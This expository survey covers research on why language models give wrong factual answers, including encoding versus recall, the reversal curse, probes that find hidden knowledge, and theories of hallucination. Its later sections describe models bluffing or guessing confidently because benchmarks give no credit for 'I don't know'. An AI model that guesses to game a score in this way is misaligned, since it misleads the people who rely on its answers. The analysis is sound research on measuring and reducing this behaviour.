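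Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already tested where facts are stored by changing them. They rewrote MLP weights so that a model would give a new answer about a subject. The edits worked best when they targeted the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the new answer carried over to other wordings without changing answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J also produced the new answer every time, but it spoiled nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects.

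The two studies disagree about where models store facts. Meng and colleagues place them in the middle MLPs, while Geva and colleagues give more weight to the early MLPs and to attention, whose own parameters often contain links between subjects and attributes. Both studies covered models with at most six billion parameters.

### How a stored fact can be out of reach

An MLP can store facts because it works like a set of keys and values. Its first layer of weights compares the incoming vector with many patterns, the keys. Its second layer adds up the corresponding output vectors, the values, each in proportion to how well its key matched:

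output = Σ (match between input and key i) × value i

Suppose a simple memory of this kind holds two facts, that bridge A opened in 1932 and that bridge B opened in 1950. Each key has length 1, and the two keys overlap by 0.6 because the names are similar. The values for the two years don't overlap. The next table shows the score of each year when the memory receives either the exact key for bridge A or a version of it shifted towards bridge B.

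| Input | Score for 1932 (right) | Score for 1950 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact key for bridge A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shifted key | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

The weights are the same in both rows. The memory holds the right year for bridge A, but a slightly inaccurate query retrieves the year for bridge B. The margin, which is how far the right answer scores above the next best one, determines how inaccurate a query can be before the memory returns the wrong answer. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys, so a memory that holds more than d facts must use overlapping keys.

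Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that MLPs can store facts in this way at the best rate that information theory allows, up to a constant factor. They also showed that any MLP is mathematically equivalent to a key-value memory of this type, after a correction for how its features vary together. For F facts with evenly spread keys and values, the smallest margin in their simplest design is at least

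1 − C · √(F log F / (m · d))

where m is the width of the MLP, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. Adding facts lowers this guarantee and adding parameters raises it. When the team put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer, it held every fact as soon as all the margins were above zero, but the transformer answered reliably only once the margins were clearly larger. Attention had to pick the key out from among junk tokens, so the MLP received a noisy version of it.

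An earlier paper from the same group, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), described this as a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how usable they are. In both papers, swapping in a different MLP replaced the facts that a small transformer gave. This is direct evidence that an MLP can hold facts, although the facts were synthetic and the transformers tiny. The experiments show how a stored fact can become unreachable, but they can't show how often this happens in a commercial model.

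Training text can also leave a model unable to retrieve a fact it has memorized. Models that had seen each invented biography in only one wording could recite it but not answer questions about it, and further training on questions about other people barely helped. Models that had seen each biography in several wordings could answer. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where in the text the information becomes available. After training on varied wordings, a model needs only a person's name to retrieve their university. After training on a single wording, it may also need the sentences that preceded the university in the biography. A question supplies the name without those sentences, so the lookup that Geva and colleagues describe has no information about the university to retrieve.

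### Separating storage from recall in 13 models

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models, so Calderon and colleagues used questions to separate encoding from recall. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia: the two encoding tests, the four recall questions and multiple-choice versions of those four.

One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. In one encoding test, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off at "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. The recall questions come without the passage. Two are direct questions about who the bassist was, and two are reverse questions about which band Paterson formed with the three others.

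The team started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find facts that had a single answer, did not change over time and were hard to guess. They checked the questions with web search and discarded any fact that had an ambiguous question. They then ran 13 models with and without thinking and graded more than four million responses. The table gives the results for six models as a percentage of all facts.

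| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% directly, and 11 to 12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2 falls outside all of these ranges, although it is newer than GPT-5. Encoded facts that it could not recall still made up 72% of its failures, and 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's. If these numbers can be taken at face value, training on more text would fix only a small part of the errors that the best models make on this kind of question.

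Differences between popular and rare facts also support this view. The researchers compared facts from the most visited fifth of the pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have mostly stored such facts but have trouble retrieving them.

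They also conclude from the Gemma 3 family that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Between the versions with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but could not recall rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had encoded far more facts, so there were more that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall improved a great deal with size, from 6% in the smallest version to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger ones.

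In 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and questions in everyday language, no difference was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the experiments with invented biographies, since the web probably repeats most facts on Wikipedia in many wordings. The direction of the question did make a difference.

### The reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed when asked what B is, a pattern they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. People don't usually need to learn a fact separately in each direction, so many researchers concluded that the models had failed to learn the connection and had only learned to continue from A to B.

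All but one of the 13 models in WikiProfile recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model which had never learned the connection should fail in both formats. They therefore read the reversal curse as a failure of recall, in which a model recognises an answer that it cannot produce.

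The multiple-choice result shows that the necessary information is in the weights, but not that the weights contain a link from the club to the band. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can look up where Oasis first played and compare the result with the question. That lookup goes from the band to the club, as in the training text. In the key-value picture, the band's name is a good key, but the club's name may be a poor key or not a key at all.

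The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the reverse link exists but is weak, later training or thinking might bring it out. If it doesn't exist, the model needs text that states the fact the other way round, which is why some researchers have proposed training on reversed text. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, but this fits both explanations. Even without a reverse link, a model could list several Manchester bands while thinking and then choose among them, much as it would in a multiple-choice question.

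### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Multiple choice tests recognition from the outside. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested it with the model's internal vectors. They defined knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

The score can come from the probabilities that the model outputs or from its internal vectors. If the internal score gives a higher K than every score based on output probabilities, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the vectors that the model computes while reading a question and a proposed answer. The probe was trained on separate questions so that it could not learn the tested facts itself.

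One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three of them, so K was 0.375, while the probe did so in all eight.

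Across about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge depends heavily on the model. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to every question, and for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the true answer to the candidates, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

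These cases are the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge, but as with the multiple-choice results, the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could pick it out. A probe that ranked candidates at random would also occasionally put the true answer first, especially when there were few candidates. Without this help, the practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, whereas accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been on the list.

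Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied how models select the first token of an answer. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions about subjects such as people and books. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could decode the right token from the middle layers, where it scored higher than up to eight answers to similar questions, but the final layer scored another token higher. Common tokens have an advantage at this stage because the model's average final vector already favours them.

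They then raised the final layer's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong because the model completed them incorrectly. For example, a model can produce the first syllable of the right name and then finish with someone else's. Decoding the right token is therefore much weaker evidence that a model stores a fact than recalling the fact.

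The same caution applies to an earlier result. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the answer for 17.2% of questions from the database DBpedia, while at least one of its five most probable tokens matched for 57.9%. They counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, and many wrong answers would pass that test. Their finding about abstention is more convincing. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and when the researchers blocked that reply, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so the model had sometimes replied "unsure" when it could have given the right answer.

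### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Naming a band's first venue, for example, has none of the intermediate steps that make thinking useful in a long mathematics problem. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20 points on rare facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 11 on popular ones. These models' answers to the same question became more consistently right, so more varied answers cannot explain the gain. Answers became less consistent in the Gemma models, which were not trained to think and were only told to reason step by step.

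In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in models that can answer with or without thinking. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. A single "Let me think" helped less. The model evidently uses the extra tokens for further computation even when they contain no reasoning. But the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on this test, and filler never fully matched real thinking.

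The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. Without thinking, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from the list and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again named Birendra, but when given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. In the key-value picture, the list of the first nine kings is probably a better query for the tenth than the question is.

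This method is risky because the model generates the helpful facts from the same weights. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts that stated at least one fact and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

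How a model thinks therefore affects what it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that models do not, by default, think in the way that best helps recall, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

### Facts that a model recalls but does not use

Recall does not guarantee a right answer either. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a detail that ruled one out. In their simplest example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein, because text about special relativity often mentions him.

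Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Under WikiProfile's definitions, a model could know each of these facts and still give the wrong name. These errors support the claim that a wrong answer need not mean missing knowledge, but better recall would not remove them.

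### How much of the gap comes from the test

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. This difference in strictness would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if the model had the same chance of passing every question, with or without the Wikipedia passage, and the results were independent of each other.

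| Chance of passing each question | Facts counted as encoded | Facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 81% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 66% |
| 88% | 98.6% | 60% |

The 90% row looks much like the results for a frontier model, although the calculation does not distinguish storage from recall. If the chance of a correct answer were 95% for popular facts and 88% for rare ones, the gap between them would be about 1 point in encoding and 21 in knowledge, close to the pattern for Gemini 3 Pro. The calculation overstates the effect because it treats results as independent, whereas a model that fails one question about a fact is likely to fail another. It still shows that the size of the reported gap depends partly on the rules for counting.

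Calderon and colleagues have good reasons for the lenient rule. One successful reproduction shows that a fact is stored, unless the model guessed it. They also tried stricter thresholds for passing a question, and the main results held. A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions, which may require a link that the model never learned. Without them, GPT-5 still failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had encoded. That share is about half the headline gap, but several times the share of facts it had not encoded.

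The results with thinking are stronger evidence, because thinking doesn't change the weights. GPT-5 recalled 21.5% of all the facts only when it could think. It must have either stored each of these facts or worked it out from other things it had stored, and facts about bassists and first gigs are hard to work out. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines encoding.

The passage in the encoding tests, which is about 100 words long, may also let a strong model guess an answer that a weaker one could not. Selecting facts that are hard to guess reduces this problem, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of them, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But the best check on guessing would be to run the same test on comparable facts that the model cannot have seen in training.

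The choice of Wikipedia limits the result more than the definitions do. Even the subjects of the least visited fifth of pages have their own encyclopedia article, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text. Many facts that people ask about concern subjects without an article. On the hardest questions in Bojie Li's test, about little-cited researchers, hardly any model answered correctly, and nobody has established whether those facts are missing from the weights or stored there but not recalled.

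To test rarer material, researchers would need a model whose training text they could search, so that they could choose facts that appear once, ten times or a hundred times. They would apply the same pass rule to completion in the original context and to ordinary questions, and include control facts from similar documents that the model never saw. The recall view would extend to rare facts if the model did much better on them than on the controls when completing the original context, but failed ordinary questions about them. If it did no better than on the controls, the facts would be missing, as Morris and colleagues found for web passages that appeared only once in a training set that far exceeded the model's capacity.

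## The view that errors follow from fitting text and from tests that reward guessing

Some wrong answers concern facts that never appeared in the training text, such as a private person's birthday. Neither lost detail nor failed recall can explain these errors, because the model never had the fact. Kalai and colleagues base their account of hallucination on such cases. They prove that after pretraining, a base model that fits its text well must produce errors at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in the text is true. This minimum can be estimated from the text. They also argue that later training teaches models to guess, because developers train them to score well on tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

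### Generating statements and judging them

A model that generated only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality, using an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can classify the items without further training. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

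If the rule wrongly accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/K, because the rule would otherwise have rejected it. The same error makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test, because only half of the test items are errors. The model therefore generates each wrongly accepted error at least twice as often as it appears on the test.

Now suppose the rule wrongly rejects valid responses. The text contains these responses, but the model gives each of them a low probability, at most 1/K. If the model is calibrated, it gives low-probability responses about the same total probability as the text does. Very little of that total can be on valid responses, since there are few of them, so most of it must be on errors.

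Adding the two cases together gives Theorem 1:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − k/K − δ

- err is the probability that the model responds with an error, when prompts come up as often as they do in the training text.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the rule misjudges.
- k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and K is the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt.
- δ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the 1/K threshold and the share of the text that those same responses make up.

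If the text never mentions a person's birthday and the true date is the only valid response, there are 364 wrong dates. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

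### Why pretraining keeps models calibrated

The theorem would be of little use if δ were large. Kalai and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy pushes it towards zero. Let A be the set of responses above the threshold, p(A) their share of the text and q(A) the probability that the model gives them. Multiply the model's probability for every response in A by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For a single prompt, the loss becomes

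L(s) = L(1) − p(A) · ln s + ln(s · q(A) + 1 − q(A))

At s = 1 the slope of this function is q(A) − p(A), and the size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. For example, if responses in A make up 80% of the text but the model gives them only 60% probability, δ is 0.2. The loss is then lowest at s ≈ 2.7, which raises the model's 60% to 80%. A large network can easily learn this adjustment, so training should leave δ small.

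A small δ is a much weaker property than a weather forecaster's calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every level. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. But base models often seem to be calibrated in the stronger sense too. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right.

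### Facts that appear once

The size of err_iiv depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary facts. In their analysis, the correct answer to each prompt is drawn at random, independently of the others, from a set of possible answers, and each training example contains either that answer or "I don't know". A model has no information about an answer that never appeared in its training text, so its error rate depends on how often prompts with missing answers come up.

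The **missing mass** is the probability that the next example from a source will be something not yet seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of examples in the sample that appear exactly once. This works because an example taken out of the sample would be new to the rest only if it appeared once.

The **singleton rate** applies the same estimate to prompts and leaves out abstentions:

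sr = number of prompts answered exactly once ÷ N

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays, six of them Einstein's, two Marie Curie's and one each for two local councillors. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 0.2, although half of the four people appear only once. It is a share of training examples and not of distinct facts. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction in their introduction, where they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The error rate in the theorem also gives more weight to people who come up more often.

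Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a bound of this kind for models without prompts or abstention. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper adds both. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 comes from each prompt having two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance variation in which examples the training set contains. The table gives the bound for a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates.

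| Training examples (N) | Allowance for luck | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it gives no information. With 100 million examples, a model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that nearly reaches this minimum, with an error rate of at most 0.20 or so for 100 million examples. The method stores every answer in the examples, even those that appear only once, so it gets every singleton right and errs only on people whose birthdays are missing. The singletons matter only because they indicate how many such people there are. For each of these people, the method gives a date as often as the text would, and it has to choose the date at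 random. If it always answered "I don't know", it would make no errors, but δ would rise to about 0.20 and cancel the bound.

The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The supplement to that version keeps the same bound for arbitrary facts, now Theorem 3, and proves that the remembering method is calibrated at every threshold.

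### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers base models trained on error-free text about arbitrary facts, each with only one possible wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways, so these two simplifications don't weaken the lower bound. The assumption of arbitrary facts is more restrictive, because some facts can be partly predicted from others. For example, a model that has learned when a city grew rich can guess the founding year of its museum better than chance.

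Real error rates could also be far above the minimum, because real models do not remember everything they have seen once. In the experiments with invented biographies, models needed hundreds of exposures to approach their full capacity. Kalai and colleagues do not report a singleton rate for any real training set or a measured δ for factual prompts. Their theorem explains why some errors must occur, but it doesn't predict the error rate of GPT-5 or any other product.

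The singleton rate also does not explain errors on facts that the text repeats many times. The paper offers other causes for these, including false statements in the text, prompts unlike anything in training, and models that are too simple for the task. For example, a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. On an even mix of the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. The paper places DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in this category, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

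Failures to recall encoded facts would also have to be among these other causes. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that most errors that frontier models make on Wikipedia facts are failures of recall. The theorem applies mainly to obscure facts missing from the training text.

### Experiments on rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singletons (facts that appear once in the training data), calibration and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 lists from the film database IMDb, then had it generate 10,000 of its own. Each list contained an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists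 that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

This slope of one half is compatible with the theory. The theory subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose along with the singletons. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between types of model and data, so they claim only that the three quantities move together as predicted.

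They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In some of the bigram experiments, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false statements. They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. In one of these, T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%.

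That figure may not apply to chatbots, because T5 models have a separate component for reading the input, while almost all current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repetition late in training increased hallucinations. Repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. The published version of their paper lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the study was not an entirely independent check on their theory.

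### Accuracy at the cost of variety

Miao and Kearns think repetition reduces errors by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and makes fewer statements about things it is unsure of. But a model that avoids errors by repeating a few familiar facts is also less useful, and they warn that it may bring those facts up where they don't belong.

Other theorists have studied this trade-off in a more abstract setting. A learner sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new valid ones, but is never told that a string is invalid. Work from the 1960s showed that the learner cannot in general identify the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that it can still learn to generate only valid strings (summarized in Das and Srivastava, 2026, *Innovation*).

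Suppose a learner has seen 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the valid set is either the even numbers or the multiples of four. If it gives only multiples of four, it will never be wrong, but it will leave out numbers such as 6 and 10 if the set is the even numbers. If it gives all even numbers, it will be wrong half the time if the set is the multiples of four. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines this choice between hallucination and mode collapse, in which a model fails to produce the full range of valid responses. According to Kalai and colleagues, this line of work shows that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse.

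*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that a program cannot learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can once experts supply labelled mistakes. Pretraining text rarely comes with such labels, but post-training can provide them.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may suggest that nothing can be done. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it says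 "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues assume that a fixed function determines the correct output for every input, and acknowledge that their proof does not account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute. Finding the year a bridge opened is not a hard computation. Kalai and colleagues accept that no model can solve every computational problem, but their framework treats "I don't know" as a valid response to a problem that is too hard.

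Das and Srivastava asked whether giving up calibration is enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They found that hallucination depends on innovation, which they define as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model can hallucinate only by generating a new statement. They also proved that, with high probability, a model that generates new statements will hallucinate. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's original bound became weaker as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound does not weaken as the training set grows, so more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

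This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption fails for arithmetic, since a calculator can correctly compute endless sums that appear in no training text, and it fails for any fact that a model can infer from others. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and a model that abstained on those it had never seen could still say many new and true things.

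In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object that a transformer cannot really abstain, because it must always produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability is not a sign that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. They conclude that no change of incentives can remove hallucinations. They propose a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

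The first objection is weak because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens that a transformer can produce, as GPT-5's abstentions on Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test show. The second objection is more serious, since a model might learn to produce the phrase without learning when it applies. But the calibration of base models and the success of Gekhman and colleagues' probes are evidence that transformers have usable signals of their own uncertainty. Those signals are imperfect, so using them could reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. The oracle experiments show that an external check can stop false answers, but they don't show that one is necessary.

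Ackermann and Emanuilov also attribute to OpenAI the view that hallucination results from incentives alone, but the first half of OpenAI's paper contradicts this. Its theorem does not involve rewards and applies to any system that fits a distribution of text, transformer or not. The two sides largely agree that pretraining produces errors but disagree about whether later training can teach a model to abstain at the right times.

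### Calibration after post-training

Post-training optimises something other than cross-entropy on ordinary text, so the argument that δ stays small no longer applies. In the GPT-4 chart, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes from several studies that training on instructions and human feedback harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. The conversational format may be part of the cause, since these models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it.

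Training models to pass automatic checks has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its average confidence also rose, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the wording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

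Miscalibration does not in itself reduce hallucination. By the theorem, a model must be miscalibrated to make fewer errors than the bound. The question-and-answer program is miscalibrated because it abstains so much, whereas these models are miscalibrated because they are too confident. Their overconfidence lowers the theoretical minimum without bringing their actual errors any closer to it.

### Why guessing pays

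Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", scores 0. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score is q if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better whenever q is above zero. For example, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

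Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way and gave no credit for abstaining. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a program can fix software faults. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions still suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Some benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark wrong answers as correct and so further reward bluffing.

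The paper compares this with a student who fills in every blank on an exam. A developer could build a model that never hallucinates and says so when it is unsure, but it would rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed. The authors argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main tests still reward guessing.

### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests and to state the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

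q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper's first version prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.) Setting t to zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Suppose a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 70% that the bridge from the first section opened in 1931. With a target of 0.5, it should answer, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a target of 0.75, it should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

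The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two models. On Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 overall, but it answered 41.1% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 31.0% for GPT-5. The table shows those results with the proposed penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

| Target t | Penalty for an error | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
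| 0 | 0 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15.9 | 24.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −66.3 | −37.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −312.9 | −223.3 |

GPT-5 scores higher under any penalty above about 0.13 points. A negative score means that the model would have done better by declining every question. But the test instructions mentioned no penalty, and both models might have abstained more if they had. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target stated openly. With a hidden penalty, the best strategy depends on an unknown severity, whereas a model that follows stated targets can do well at all of them. They call following stated targets in this way behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking for a numerical confidence.

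Developers can also build the incentive into training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for stating accurate confidence as well as for being right. They report that this improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it.

### Whether incentives explain the errors models make

It is easy to prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but much harder to show that this is why chatbots hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to test this. Benchmarks also can't be the only influence on developers, since OpenAI released a GPT-5 model that abstained far more often than o3 even though this lowered its accuracy score.

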